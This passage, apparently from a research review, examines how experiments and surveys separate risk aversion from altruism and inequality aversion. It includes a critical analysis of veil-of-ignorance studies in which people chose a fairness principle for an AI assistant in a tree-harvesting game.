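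The remedy comes from research on patience. In *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) asked Danish adults about risky and delayed payments and estimated the two attitudes together. People discounted the future much less than earlier studies had suggested, because the earlier estimates counted some of the curvature of utility as impatience. For altruism, Gauriot and colleagues recommend three tasks that cover risks to the chooser, risks to the other person, and dividing money. A quicker check is to find the gift to the other person that the chooser values as much as 1 dollar for themselves, then repeat the question with 2 and 3 dollars. If the gift doubles and triples, utility has the same curvature for the chooser's money as for the other person's.

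Gauriot, Heger and Slonim later measured risk aversion and altruism together in a laboratory experiment and found that the problem also occurs with real participants. Their 2022 paper, *Eliciting Preferences for Risk and Altruism*, reports that the usual assumptions about risk significantly biased the estimates of altruism, which was especially troublesome when comparing men with women and richer people with poorer people. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* (Kimball, Reck and colleagues, 2024) also estimates risk aversion and the curvature of altruism as separate quantities, using hypothetical survey questions.

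### A model with separate places for caution and fairness

Feldman and López Vargas go further by estimating caution, altruism and both kinds of fairness for each person. Their model works in two steps. It first turns each pair of payoffs into a single amount that the chooser would find equally good if both people received it:

$$g = \left[(1-w)\,x^{k} + w\,y^{k} - \theta\big((1-\delta)\,|x^{k}-y^{k}| + \delta D\big)\right]^{1/k}$$

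This version applies when k is positive. The letters w and k mean the same as in the budget experiments. The new term subtracts a penalty for inequality of strength θ (theta). A share δ of the penalty depends on D, which measures how different the two people's chances are, and the rest depends on the gap in what they end up with. The second step applies the ordinary utility function with the chooser's ρ to every possible g and averages the results.

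If both people always receive the same amount, g equals that amount, so only ρ matters. If one person wins whenever the other loses, D is zero, but the gap between their results still counts.

It seems natural to expect that anyone who dislikes gaps will avoid a toss with opposite luck. The model gives a more complicated answer. Take a chooser with a ρ of 1, a w of 0.25, a k of 1, a θ of 0.1 and a δ of 0.2. The table gives the certain payment to both people that this chooser would value as much as each toss:

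| Possible amounts | Both people get the same result | They get opposite results |
|---|---|---|
| 55 or 48 | 51.4 | 50.9 |
| 100 or 20 | 44.7 | 49.7 |

With the small gamble, the chooser prefers to share the other person's luck, as we would expect. With the large one, they prefer opposite luck, despite the gap of 80. The chooser is risk-averse and cares somewhat about the other person, so they value the certainty that one of the two will get the 100. Altruism can therefore hide a real dislike of inequality.

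Feldman and López Vargas ran the experiment online with 158 participants at a university in Lima. Each made 178 decisions: 50 divisions of a guaranteed sum, 50 gambles with shared luck, the same 50 with opposite luck, and 28 choices of how likely each person was to get the better result. Participants chose the completely safe option 51% more often when luck was opposite than when it was shared, but about the same number put everything on the riskier option in both cases. This fits the pattern in the table, since the dislike of gaps between people's results matters most when the alternative is a small gamble.

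They then fitted the model to the 118 people whose choices were reasonably consistent. The median ρ was 1.7, with half of the participants between 0.7 and 11. The median weight on the other person was 0.25. θ was more than negligible for 99 people, and its median was 0.11. The median δ was 0.21, so gaps in results usually mattered more than gaps in chances, although about a third of people put more weight on chances. When the researchers predicted a held-out tenth of the decisions from the rest, their model did better than Saito's on the tasks that involved risk.

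More altruistic participants also tended to be more averse to inequality. Those who were more cautious about shared gambles tended to care more about equality, relative to the total, when they divided sums that involved no risk. If this second link is real, a sample of cautious people will contain a disproportionate number of egalitarians. Brennan, González and colleagues (2008) found no relation between attitudes to risk and concern for others in an earlier experiment, and Heufer and colleagues found none among their social types. Part of the link in Lima may come from the method, because ρ and k jointly determine the model's predictions for opposite luck, so an error in one can cause an error in the other.

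The preference for shared luck isn't universal either. Clist, D'Exelle and Verschoor (2024), in *Risk Taking With Social Consequences*, had 320 people from villages in eastern Uganda choose among eight gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 7,000 to an even chance of 22,000 or nothing. Each person's choice also applied to an anonymous partner. About two fifths took more risk when the partner's luck was opposite to theirs, a third took less, and a quarter took the same amount.

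Clist and colleagues call the largest group "ex post inequality seeking". They suggest that these people are glad when somebody does well, even if it isn't them, and may expect the winner to share. They also note that a wish to keep the pair's total safe would produce the same choices, as in the insurance effect in the table above. Some of these villagers may therefore dislike inequality but accept more of it in return for a guarantee that one of the two will win. The labels are also rough for individuals, since only a slim majority kept the same label when paired with a second partner.

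### Separating chances, outcomes and the group's total

Rohde and Rohde (2015), in *Managing social risks*, combined the spectator's fixed payment with choices about risk. They asked 55 students in Rotterdam to choose how ten other people would receive money. The spectator always got 7.50 euros. In the simplest version, the ten people could receive 10 or 5 euros each, in one of these ways:

- **Separate draws:** each person has their own even chance of 10 or 5.
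- **One draw for all:** everyone gets 10 or everyone gets 5.
- **Random winners:** chance picks five people to get 10, and the others get 5.
- **Chosen winners:** the five people with the lowest sum of digits in their student numbers get 10.
- **No risk:** everyone gets 7.50.

The average is 7.50 under every procedure. Random and chosen winners lead to the same final amounts, but only random selection gives everybody an equal chance. A preference between them can therefore only reflect ex ante fairness, as long as the spectator has no view about student numbers.

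Over three versions with different prizes and odds, the students chose as follows:

| More popular | Less popular | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Random winners | Chosen winners | 68% to 32% |
| One draw for all | Random winners | 61% to 39% |
| No risk | Random winners | 64% to 36% |
| Separate draws | Random winners | 73% to 27% |
| Separate draws | One draw for all | 58% to 42% |
| No risk | Separate draws | 53% to 47% |

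All of these differences except the last are statistically significant, so Diamond's preference for the coin toss appears among people who had nothing to gain from it.

Caution and a single dislike of inequality can't explain the other choices. Rohde and Rohde add a fourth quantity, the risk to the group's total. One draw for everyone makes the total very uncertain, random winners make it certain, and separate draws fall in between. If each attitude is stable, only two combinations fit the majority's choices, and both include a dislike of unequal chances. In the first, people dislike unequal results and a risky total but like individuals to face risk. In the second, they dislike risk to individuals but like unequal results and a risky total. A statistical model supported the second combination, and a further analysis suggested that about two thirds of the students fitted it.

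Nearly three quarters of the students preferred separate draws, even though these produce almost as much inequality as random winners. It seems unlikely that most of them wanted unequal results. People may like each person to have their own draw, and a model without a term for that would have to attribute the preference to something else. Rohde and Rohde suggest instead that spectators avoid procedures that make them feel responsible for what happens. Either way, their experiment shows that people can want chances shared fairly and still tolerate considerable inequality in the results.

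Michał Krawczyk and Fabrice Le Lec let participants give another person some of their own chance of winning a prize. Many did, which a concern for final results alone can't explain. Participants gave more when the two people had separate draws and both could win, which suggests that final results matter too.

Brock, Lange and Ozbay got a similar result from six games in which anyone who cared only about average payoffs would have behaved the same way every time. Participants gave less when the recipient would get a chance of a prize than when the recipient would get a guaranteed sum with the same average value. Fehr and Charness conclude from this literature that people on average care about both chances and results, but weigh them very differently.

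### Whether people are as cautious for others as for themselves

A spectator who picks a safe option for strangers may be applying her own caution, a special caution for other people, or no particular attitude. Research on choices for others could show which is most likely, but Agranov and colleagues' free and costly methods gave opposite results. In one of their two gambles, 60% of people seemed more cautious for themselves under the free method, and 27% seemed more cautious for the other person. Under the costly method, the figures were 24% and 45%, excluding selfish participants.

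The costly method measures everything in the chooser's own money. Suppose Dana finds 9 dollars for certain as good as an even chance of 18.50 or nothing. The experimenter multiplies these amounts by 1.5 and makes somebody else the recipient, so the options become a certain 13.50 or an even chance of 27.75 or nothing. Dana then says how much money for herself would be as good as each option for the other person. If she answers 4 dollars for the certain payment and 3 for the gamble, she is more cautious for the other person than for herself. Caring less about that person would lower both answers but would not change which is larger.

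But Dana could have another reason for valuing the gamble at only 3 dollars. Christine Exley found that people give less to charity when the charity's payoff is uncertain, and concluded that they use the risk as an excuse to be selfish. The costly method gives Dana the same excuse. The free method doesn't, but it also gives selfish people no reason to think about their answers. So I would not treat either result as a measure of caution alone.

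The size of the effect is even less certain than its direction. When Agranov and colleagues fitted utility functions to the costly choices, 81% of individuals appeared more cautious for the other person, far more than the 39% to 45% in the direct comparisons. The functions have no separate weight for how much the chooser cares about the other person. Gauriot and colleagues simulated the same kind of omission, using artificial participants who had a ρ of 0.6 for both people and gave the other person a weight of one third. A researcher who assumed equal weights would estimate a ρ of 0.46 for the chooser's own money and 0.69 for the other person's, and would wrongly report extra caution for others. The direct comparisons avoid this problem, so they are better evidence.

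Agranov and colleagues also found almost no relationship between how cautious people were with their own money and how their caution changed when the money went to someone else. Carol's private gambles are therefore a poor guide to whether she would be bolder or more careful as a spectator. To separate her caution on behalf of strangers from her views about fairness, a researcher has to ask her about risks that only a stranger would bear.

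## Surveys that ask about imaginary societies

Laboratory experiments can pay people for their choices only when the sums are small, and several of those described so far paid about ten dollars. Harsanyi and Rawls were writing about how people fare over whole lives. Surveys can cover incomes on that scale by describing imaginary societies, although the answers don't affect what respondents actually earn. The larger amounts also make selfish caution a more plausible motive. It explained Carol's choice poorly when the benefit was a small part of her income, but in most of these surveys the amount is a person's entire income.

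### Choosing a society for a grandchild

Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, asked 324 students to choose on behalf of an imagined grandchild. In one task, the students chose between lotteries over the grandchild's income within the same society, so inequality gave them no reason to prefer one lottery to another. In the other task, they chose between societies with different amounts of inequality. The grandchild's income in each society was certain, so risk aversion gave them no reason to prefer the more equal one. When people choose between societies from behind a veil of ignorance, their income risk and the society's inequality change together.

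The second task gives an estimate of inequality aversion if we assume that living in a society is worth

$$y\,(1-\gamma v)$$

Here y is the grandchild's income and v is the society's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of incomes divided by their average. The parameter γ measures how much the inequality matters. If a student is indifferent between societies A and B, then

$$\gamma = \frac{y_A - y_B}{y_A v_A - y_B v_B}$$

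Suppose the grandchild would earn 24,000 Swedish kronor in a society with a coefficient of variation of 0.3, or 20,000 in one with 0.2. A student who finds these equally good has a γ of 4,000/3,200, or 1.25. That student would give up a sixth of the grandchild's income for the more equal society.

The median risk aversion was between 2 and 3, well above the 0.65 that Carol needed, so a typical student would choose 50 each behind the veil even if they didn't care about equality. Women and left-wing voters were more averse than others to both risk and inequality. A researcher who asked only veil questions would therefore find that these groups chose more equal societies, but could not tell how much of the difference was due to concern for fairness.

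γ can include self-interest even when the grandchild's income is fixed, because a student may expect a more equal society to have less crime or better public services, which would benefit the grandchild.

The estimate also depends heavily on the formula. The example student's answers would fit the alternative formula y/v^γ just as well, with a γ of 0.45. The two formulas give the same results for the societies in the question but different results for more unequal ones. The table shows the income the grandchild would need to be as well off as with 20,000 kronor in a society with a coefficient of variation of 0.2.

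| Coefficient of variation | Income needed, first formula | Income needed, alternative formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| 0.4 | 30,000 | 27,300 |
| 0.6 | 60,000 | 32,800 |
| 0.8 | no income is enough | 37,300 |

Adding up the first formula's value for everyone in a society gives a total proportional to the average income minus γ times the standard deviation. Raising one person's income increases the average, but it also increases the standard deviation if that person is above average. With a γ of 1.25, the total falls whenever the extra money goes to someone more than 0.8 standard deviations above the average. In a society with an average income of 20,000 and a standard deviation of 4,000, a planner who followed this formula would refuse anyone earning more than 23,200 a pay rise, even if it took nothing from anyone else. Few people who prefer the more equal society for a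 grandchild would knowingly endorse that refusal.

### Judging a society, joining it and gambling alone

The students who chose for a grandchild did not choose behind a veil of ignorance. Bosmans and Schokkaert (2004) added that case in *Social Welfare, the Veil of Ignorance and Purely Individual Risk*. They gave three groups of Belgian students the same eight choices between two firms, whose jobs paid 2,500, 1,500 or 500 euros and were otherwise identical.

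- The first group judged which firm would produce more social welfare if it employed 100 new graduates.
- The second group imagined being one of the 100, with an equal chance of every position.
- The third group imagined being a single graduate with the same odds, and heard nothing about anyone else.

Bosmans (2006), in *Measuring economic inequality and inequality aversion*, gives the detailed results. The table shows the percentage of each group that picked firm B in four of the eight choices.

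| Firm A | Firm B | Judging | Behind the veil | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 earn 1,500 | 80 earn 2,500, 20 earn 500 | 45% | 51% | 43% |
| 25 earn 1,500, 75 earn 500 | 20 earn 2,500, 80 earn 500 | 66% | 77% | 78% |
| 75 earn 2,500, 25 earn 1,500 | 95 earn 2,500, 5 earn 500 | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| 80 earn 1,500, 20 earn 500 | 64 earn 2,500, 36 earn 500 | 61% | 60% | 45% |

The moral judgment differs most clearly from the private gamble in the third row. Most students would accept a 5% chance of the worst job for themselves, but only 37% of the judges thought it better for 5 graduates out of 100 to have that job so that 20 more could have the best one. In the fourth row, by contrast, the judges were more willing than the private gamblers to accept the unequal firm.

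Bosmans and Schokkaert conclude that choices behind the veil fall between ethical judgments and private choices. Their statistical tests partly support this. The judges differed significantly from the private gamblers on four of the eight choices and from the veil group on two, while the veil group differed significantly from the private gamblers on only one. But the share of the veil group picking firm B was between the other two groups' shares on only three choices. On the other five, the veil group picked firm B most often. Over all eight choices, the judges picked firm B 55% of the time, the private gamblers 59% and the veil group 65%.

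If caution and a concern for equality simply added up behind the veil, that group should have been the least willing to pick firm B. Frignani and Ponti's laboratory results were similarly puzzling. The groups were made up of different students, about 90 in each, so chance may explain part of the pattern. Still, subtracting one group's average from another's would be an unsafe way to estimate concern for fairness.

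The answers also cast doubt on whether ρ summarizes anyone's attitude. Under the formula for ρ, all eight choices have the same threshold of about 1.75, so someone with a lower ρ should always pick firm B and someone with a higher ρ should always pick firm A. Only 10% to 13% of each group gave eight answers consistent with expected utility theory, compared with 0.8% for random answers.

The first two rows show the problem. The second choice applies the first to only 25 of the 100 graduates and gives the other 75 jobs paying 500 whichever firm is chosen. Under the independence axiom, this should not change anyone's preference. Yet the share picking firm B rose from 43% to 78% among the private gamblers, and by more than 20 percentage points in the other groups. A researcher would put the median private ρ above 1.75 based on the first question and below 1.75 based on the second. The judges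 were not gambling but showed the same inconsistency, so the problem affects estimates of both motives.

*To Be or not To Be Involved* (2006) also compares how people rank risky payoffs with how they rank income distributions, and reports systematic differences between the two, whatever the respondents' cultural background.

### How well caution predicts inequality aversion

A developer who knows only how risk-averse people are might use that as an estimate of their inequality aversion. Harsanyi's theory offers some support for this, because it derives the extra weight on the poor from the curvature of the utility function that people reveal when they gamble. Kimball and colleagues measured risk aversion and inequality aversion separately in a telephone survey of 278 Americans in February 2005, and asked 207 of them the same questions again that August.

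For inequality, they asked which would make a bigger difference: 1,000 dollars to a family with an income like the respondent's, or 4,000 dollars to a similar family with twice the income. They then raised or lowered the larger sum. If an extra dollar is worth income to the power of −η (eta), the two gifts are equally valuable when the richer family gets

$$1{,}000 \times 2^{\eta}$$

dollars. Someone who is indifferent at 4,000 has an η of 2, and someone who is indifferent at 8,000 has an η of 3. A second set of questions compared the respondent's income with half of it.

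In the questions about risk, respondents chose between a job that guaranteed their current income for life and one that might raise or lower it. In the large gamble, the risky job had an even chance of doubling their income or cutting it by some fraction, such as a third. In the small gamble, the risky job could raise their income by only 20%.

| Question | Median curvature |
|---|---|
| Inequality, own income and twice that | 2.7 |
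| Inequality, half of own income and own income | 2.3 |
| Risk, large gamble | 4.7 |
| Risk, small gamble | 12.9 |

Under the formula for ρ, the last two numbers should be the same, but they are far apart. Using either for decisions about inequality would be a serious mistake. To do as much good as $1,000 for the poorer family, a gift to the richer one would have to be between about $4,900 and $6,700 at the median η, and about $26,000 at a curvature of 4.7.

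More cautious people might still tend to be more egalitarian. To find out, Kimball and colleagues had to account for response error, because the questions are hard to answer by telephone and many people gave a different answer six months later. Their statistical model treats each answer as the person's true curvature (on a logarithmic scale) plus an error, with the errors in the two interviews unrelated. It therefore counts what stays the same from February to August as the trait and the rest as error.

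The correction is large. The estimates imply that the stable part accounts for about 40% of the variation in answers to the first inequality question and just under half for the risk questions. Even if the two traits were perfectly correlated, a single answer about inequality in one interview and a single answer about risk in the other would have a correlation of only about 0.44. A true correlation of 0.3 would be measured as 0.13.

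After the correction, the two measures of inequality aversion have a correlation of 0.84 and the two measures of risk aversion have one of 0.87. The correlations between the traits are much lower:

| | Risk, large gamble | Risk, small gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality, own income and twice that | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Inequality, half of own income and own income | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Kimball and colleagues summarise these as a correlation of about 0.3. Different questions about the same trait agree well, so noise cannot be the main reason that questions about different traits agree poorly. But the exact figure is uncertain. The highest of the four has a 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.63, and Kimball and colleagues call the link only suggestive because they examined so many correlations.

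A correlation of 0.3 makes one trait a poor proxy for the other. Risk aversion would account for 9% of the variation in inequality aversion, and knowing it would make the typical prediction error about 5% smaller. If both traits follow a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale, as Kimball and colleagues assume, about 60 of every 100 people who are more cautious than the median will also be more inequality-averse than the median. Guessing at random would give 50, and a perfect measure of the other question about caution would give about 84.

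The inequality questions also leave out much of what Frank cares about, because they are only about how useful money is to each family. Frank could think money equally useful to both and still object to the gap. Kimball and colleagues chose this wording to learn what curvature people would want in a utilitarian social welfare function. They also excluded the answers of people who denied that 1,000 dollars means more to a poor family than to a rich one. These people made up about a tenth of the sample in the first interview, and excluding their answers probably makes the median η a little too high.

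Women had a higher median η than men on both questions, in line with the Swedish results, while income made little difference. People varied less in inequality aversion than in any other trait in the survey, which surprised Kimball and colleagues given how fiercely Americans argue about redistribution. They suggest that Americans may disagree more about what taxes cost the economy than about whether a dollar does more good for the poor.

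### Trading life satisfaction instead of money

Cooper and colleagues replaced income with life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. In April 2025, they recruited 300 people to match the UK population by age, sex and party support. Participants rated descriptions of five lives, from someone with a job and family they loved to someone who was ill, lonely and short of money. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

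In the personal questions, participants imagined a medical decision between a guaranteed life and a gamble that could lead to a better or worse one. In the questions about society, they imagined choosing between a policy that gave everyone the same life and one that gave some people a better life and others a worse one. Participants knew that the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose.

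The chance of the worse outcome started at 1 in 2 and fell to 1 in 5, 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and eventually 1 in a million, until the participant accepted. If p is the chance at which someone is indifferent, a loss counts for them as much as

$$\lambda = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

gains of the same size. A λ (lambda) of 1 means that the person is neutral.

In each question that did not involve death, the median λ was 2.2 for personal risk and 6.1 for inequality. These values are approximate. A λ of 2.2 means that someone refuses at 1 in 2 and accepts at 1 in 5, and a λ of 6.1 means that they refuse at 1 in 5 and accept at 1 in 10, so the medians are only one step apart. The difference was much larger when the worst outcome was death. If living the worst of the five lives, the median participant would accept a 1 in 5 chance of death for a somewhat better life, but would refuse even 1 in 10 for society.

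Excluding the questions about death, 79% of participants were averse to personal risk and 87% to inequality. Cooper and colleagues also report that 73% were more averse to inequality than to personal risk, though the heading in their results table indicates that this figure includes people equally averse to both.

The correlation between the two aversions was 0.62, about twice as high as in the American survey, without any correction for response error. But the policy questions put participants behind a veil of ignorance, so their answers reflected aversion to personal risk as well as any concern for equality. The American questions about families involved no risk to the respondent. Cooper and colleagues also used the same lives and the same falling odds for both kinds of question, so someone who habitually refused until the odds became very small would score high on both. The correlation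 therefore measures how well private gambles predict choices behind a veil, not how well risk aversion predicts concern for fairness.

The gap between the two medians also has several possible explanations. Participants always answered the personal questions first, and the personal and social stories differed in more than the number of people affected. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people may be more careful with the lives of others, either from a habit of precaution or because they don't know what others would want. The second reason resembles Buchak's argument for caution towards strangers.

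Neither aversion was related to political alignment (for inequality, the correlation was −0.05). This conflicts with the Swedish finding about left-wing voters, perhaps because the questions here were about life satisfaction. Cooper and colleagues suggest that such questions don't remind people of party positions or their own income, and that describing imaginary outcomes without mentioning the current distribution keeps people's views of the status quo from affecting their answers.

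To show what the answers would mean for policy, Cooper and colleagues calculated what level of life satisfaction, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual UK distribution, which averages 7.45. Based on the personal choices, it was 6.99 using the mean of participants' utilities and 6.80 using the median. Based on the choices for society, it was 6.53 and 5.69. The last figure implies that a typical participant would give up 1.76 points of average life satisfaction for complete equality.

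Because people overweight very small chances, they would look more cautious than they are in a survey that asks about chances as small as 1 in a million. A standard correction for this reduced the largest sacrifice from 1.76 points to 0.74, and the most extreme correction that Cooper and colleagues tried reduced it to at most 0.36. Nobody had measured how people weigh chances below 1 in 100, so the corrections are extrapolations, but a developer who used these utilities would have to choose one.

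Cooper and colleagues argue from their results that AI systems making decisions for others, especially for large populations, should be more precautionary. They also think designers may have less need to allow for political differences when modelling what people value. They want limits that no gain in total well-being could override, and they advise that no system that needs such utilities should operate without human supervision, "certainly not at the present time, and perhaps never".

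The advice about precaution is less specific than it seems, because the survey doesn't establish why people were more cautious for society. Suppose a system can choose a policy that will make everyone better off or everyone worse off. The system should be wary of that policy if participants were protecting others from risk, but it has much less reason to be if they disliked gaps between people, since everyone will end up in the same position.

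### Separating the components, and asking again

Questions about two other people can separate risk aversion from concern for fairness. *Decomposing social risk preferences for health and wealth* (Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen, 2023) measured four attitudes in a large representative sample: to risk for individuals, risk for the group as a whole, unequal chances and unequal results. Rohde and Rohde used the same four attitudes to explain the choices of 55 students. Participants in the 2023 study divided gains or losses in health or wealth between two anonymous recipients. For gains, the average participant was averse to both risk and inequality, in both health and wealth.

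Attema, L'haridon and van de Kuilen (2026) repeated their design with a large Dutch panel in *On the Stability of Social Risk Preferences for Health and Wealth*. They again found that inequality aversion was common and that people were less risk-averse about losses than about gains. The largest group of participants had utilitarian preferences, followed by a group that cared about final results and one that cared about chances.

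Individuals' answers were much less consistent across the two waves than the averages were, with correlations that were positive but modest. The American survey showed that response error alone can produce low correlations between raw answers, so these people's values may have changed less than their answers did. Either way, a single round of such questions is better for describing a population than for deciding how an AI system should treat a particular user.

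### When an answer costs nothing

People give up nothing by choosing equality in a survey, and the choice may let them think well of themselves. This would raise estimates of inequality aversion but not of risk aversion, since preferring a safe job is not especially admirable. It could therefore produce the same gap that Cooper and colleagues found, even if people's real concern for equality were weaker than estimated.

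Self-image can't have dominated all the answers. On average, 55% of the Belgian judges said they preferred the more unequal firm, which always had the higher average pay. In the American survey, people seemed to favour whichever family had an income like their own, and Kimball and colleagues think this explains why the two inequality questions gave different medians. Favouring people like oneself isn't flattering, and it shows that self-interest can affect judgments about other people even when no real money is involved.

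The risk answers are better validated than the inequality answers. Kimball and colleagues cite earlier work that linked answers to similar job questions with smoking and with holding risky assets. They leave to future research whether the inequality answers predict behaviour or political beliefs. They note that voting is a poor test because a vote for redistribution also depends on what the voter thinks it will cost.

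Imaginary societies also leave out why some people have more than others. *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021), a review of surveys and experiments, found that people care a great deal about where income differences come from, and that many reject the principle that moving money from a richer person to a poorer one is always an improvement. A student choosing a society for a grandchild has to guess whether its rich people worked harder or inherited their money, so two students with the same idea of fairness could choose differently.

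## Veil-of-ignorance studies about AI systems

Weidinger and colleagues asked people whom an AI assistant should help if it can't help everyone in a group equally. This question is narrower than those in surveys about imaginary societies, and an AI developer could really face it. Most people behind a veil of ignorance wanted the assistant to help the worst-off, and the researchers concluded that fairness explained this better than risk aversion did. The finding about what people chose is fairly well supported, but the conclusion about why they chose it depends on comparing two very different measures.

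### Choosing a rule for a tree-harvesting assistant

Weidinger and colleagues ran five online studies with 2,508 people in the United Kingdom and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four players, each with their own field, and one AI assistant served the whole group. The other three players were bots, although in four of the studies the researchers told participants they were people. Players were randomly assigned dense or sparse fields. The researchers promised participants larger bonuses for larger harvests, up to £1.50.

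Each participant chose one of two principles for the assistant. Under the *maximising principle*, it would collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields. Under the *prioritarian principle*, it would collect trees for "the players who are most disadvantaged". About half chose behind the veil, before they learned which field they had. The rest, a control group, already knew their field when they chose.

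Suppose the fields yield 10, 20, 40 and 60 trees without help, and the assistant can add either 8 trees to each of the two poorest fields or 12 to each of the two richest.

| Principle | Poorest field | Second | Third | Richest field | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritarian | 18 | 28 | 40 | 60 | 36.5 |
| Maximising | 10 | 20 | 52 | 72 | 38.5 |

With these invented numbers, a selfish person behind the veil would choose the prioritarian principle if their ρ was above about 0.36. A risk-neutral person with Fehr-Schmidt preferences would choose it if their α and β added up to more than 0.3. So Carol and Frank would again make the same choice.

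The next table shows how much the veil increased the odds of choosing the prioritarian principle. If half of the people who knew their field chose it, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% of those behind the veil did, and a ratio of 9.3 would mean that 90% did.

| Study | People analysed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic version | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2. Larger repeat of the basic version | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
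| 3. Real-time game with an avatar | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4. Participants knew the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5. Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 196 | not significant (p = 0.21) |

The figure of 9.3 is probably much too high. It comes from a small study, and the two large, preregistered studies found ratios between 2 and 3.

In study 5, participants saw bar charts of the harvests but no description of the principles in words. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need such a description to reason effectively about morality. Alternatively, the phrase "most disadvantaged" may hint at the right answer. Either explanation would count against caution as the main motive, because Carol needs only the numbers in the chart to see which principle is safer. But the null result is weak evidence, because if study 5 was about as precise as study 1, it had only about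 a one in three chance of detecting an effect as large as study 2's.

Some accounts of the research overlook this result. In *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the "veil of ignorance"*, Dolan (2023) reported that the veil had an effect in all five studies. In *How can we build human values into AI?*, Gabriel and McKee (2023) wrote that people behind the veil preferred the prioritarian principle in all five versions. This second claim can be true even if the veil made no difference in study 5, since people who knew which field was theirs may have preferred that principle too.

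### Standing by the choice after the veil is lifted

After the harvest, the researchers picked a random field for each participant and asked which principle they would choose if they played again from there. The most informative answers came from people whose first choice had helped them but would not help them in the new field. Carol would switch to the maximising principle, which is better for her once she knows she has a rich field and has nothing left to insure against.

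In study 2, 66% of the people who had chosen the prioritarian principle behind the veil kept it when it would no longer help them, compared with 30% in the control group. Among people who had chosen the maximising principle and then faced a move to a poor field, only 29% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept it, compared with 33% in the control group. For both principles together, the veil raised the odds of keeping a choice by a factor of 8.6 in study 1, 3.8 in study 2 and 3.3 in study 3. The differences in studies 4 and 5 were not significant.

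The 66% figure is better evidence against a purely selfish explanation than anything the participants said about their motives. But the second round was hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by standing by the prioritarian principle. The researchers had also just asked them to explain their first choice, and someone who has just written that helping the poorest is fair may not want to abandon them. A general wish to be consistent can't be the whole reason, because most people who had chosen the maximising principle switched. But their switch looked generous as well as serving their interests, whereas giving up the prioritarian principle would have looked greedy.

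The difference from the control group can also arise without the veil changing anyone's values. Suppose 30 out of 100 people always want to help the worst-off, 40 are selfish and cautious, and 30 are selfish and willing to take risks. If they all know they have a poor field, all 100 choose the prioritarian principle, and 30% stand by it after moving to a rich field. Behind the veil, only the first two groups choose it. The same 30 people stand by it, but they are now 43% of the 70 who chose it.

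This probably doesn't explain the whole difference in study 2. If 30% of people were committed to the principle and the veil changed nobody, those people could make up 66% of the participants who chose it behind the veil only if at most 45% of participants there chose it. Weidinger and colleagues report that a majority did. But the percentages come from 262 people divided among four groups, so chance could account for some of the difference.

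### Comparing a risk questionnaire with stated reasons

Some machine-learning researchers had assumed that risk aversion drives choices behind the veil. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) argues that a rational person in that position would try to minimise risk and insure against ending up as someone who benefits little. On that view, the veil is a guide to fairness because people behind it want this insurance.

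Weidinger and colleagues tested whether attitudes to risk, political views or concern for fairness predicted people's choices behind the veil. They measured the first two with a short questionnaire at the end. To measure concern for fairness, they asked "Why did you choose this principle?" and had raters record whether each answer mentioned fairness, equality or equitability.

| Predictor | Variation explained, study 1 | Variation explained, study 4 (known bots) |
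|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to risk | 6.5% | 8.9% |
| Stated fairness reasons | 51.2% | 29.8% |

Political views explained no more than 2.5% in study 1. These percentages are Nagelkerke's R² values, which measure how much a predictor improves a model's fit, on a scale where perfect prediction is 100%. Each comes from a separate regression with a single predictor, so the percentages for the two motives can overlap and don't show what share of the choices each motive explains.

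Errors in measuring risk aversion make it appear to explain less of people's choices than it does. Suppose half of the people behind the veil are cautious and half are bold, and that 85% of the cautious people and 45% of the bold people choose the prioritarian principle. If the questionnaire measured caution perfectly, Nagelkerke's R² would be 23%. If it instead misclassified a quarter of each group, 75% of the people labeled cautious and 55% of those labeled bold would choose the prioritarian principle. R² would then fall to 6%, close to what Weidinger and colleagues found, even though caution would affect choices as much as before.

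More generally, if the questionnaire has a correlation of r with the caution that affects the choice, and the error is random, then approximately

$$R^2_{\text{observed}} = r^2 \times R^2_{\text{true}}$$

With an r of 0.5, the true figures would be about 26% in study 1 and 36% in study 4, which is more than stated fairness explained among the bots. For the figures to match stated fairness, r would have to be about 0.36 in study 1 and 0.55 in study 4.

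Correlations that low are plausible. In the American telephone survey by Kimball and colleagues, just under half of the variation in answers about risk was stable over six months, which corresponds to an r of about 0.7 even if the questions measure exactly the right trait. A short questionnaire may also measure people's general view of themselves, which may not match how they would gamble on a harvest of trees. But fairness reasons are a noisy measure too, because some people who cared about fairness may have written something else. Correcting for that would raise the 51.2% as well. The correction therefore shows only that the reported gap could be much too large, not that caution mattered more.

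### Why a later explanation may overstate fairness

The participants explained their choices after learning which field they had and how the round turned out. People asked to justify a decision may give the most respectable reason that fits it. "It was fairer" fits the prioritarian principle much better than the maximising one, so the explanation may indicate which principle someone chose without showing why they chose it.

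This could produce the whole result in study 1. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 65 might choose the prioritarian principle purely out of caution. If 47 of them afterwards called it fair, as did 2 of the 35 who chose the maximising principle, stated fairness would explain 51% of the variation in choices, even though fairness motivated nobody. There is no evidence that participants' stated reasons differed this much from their real motives, but the 51.2% figure doesn't rule this out.

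Weidinger and colleagues quote a participant who didn't know whether they would get a good field and so "figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone". They present this as an example of how the veil leads people to think about fairness. Carol could have written the same sentence, since it starts from uncertainty about one's own field. The raters nearly always agreed about which answers mentioned fairness, but they could not check whether fairness was the reason for the choice.

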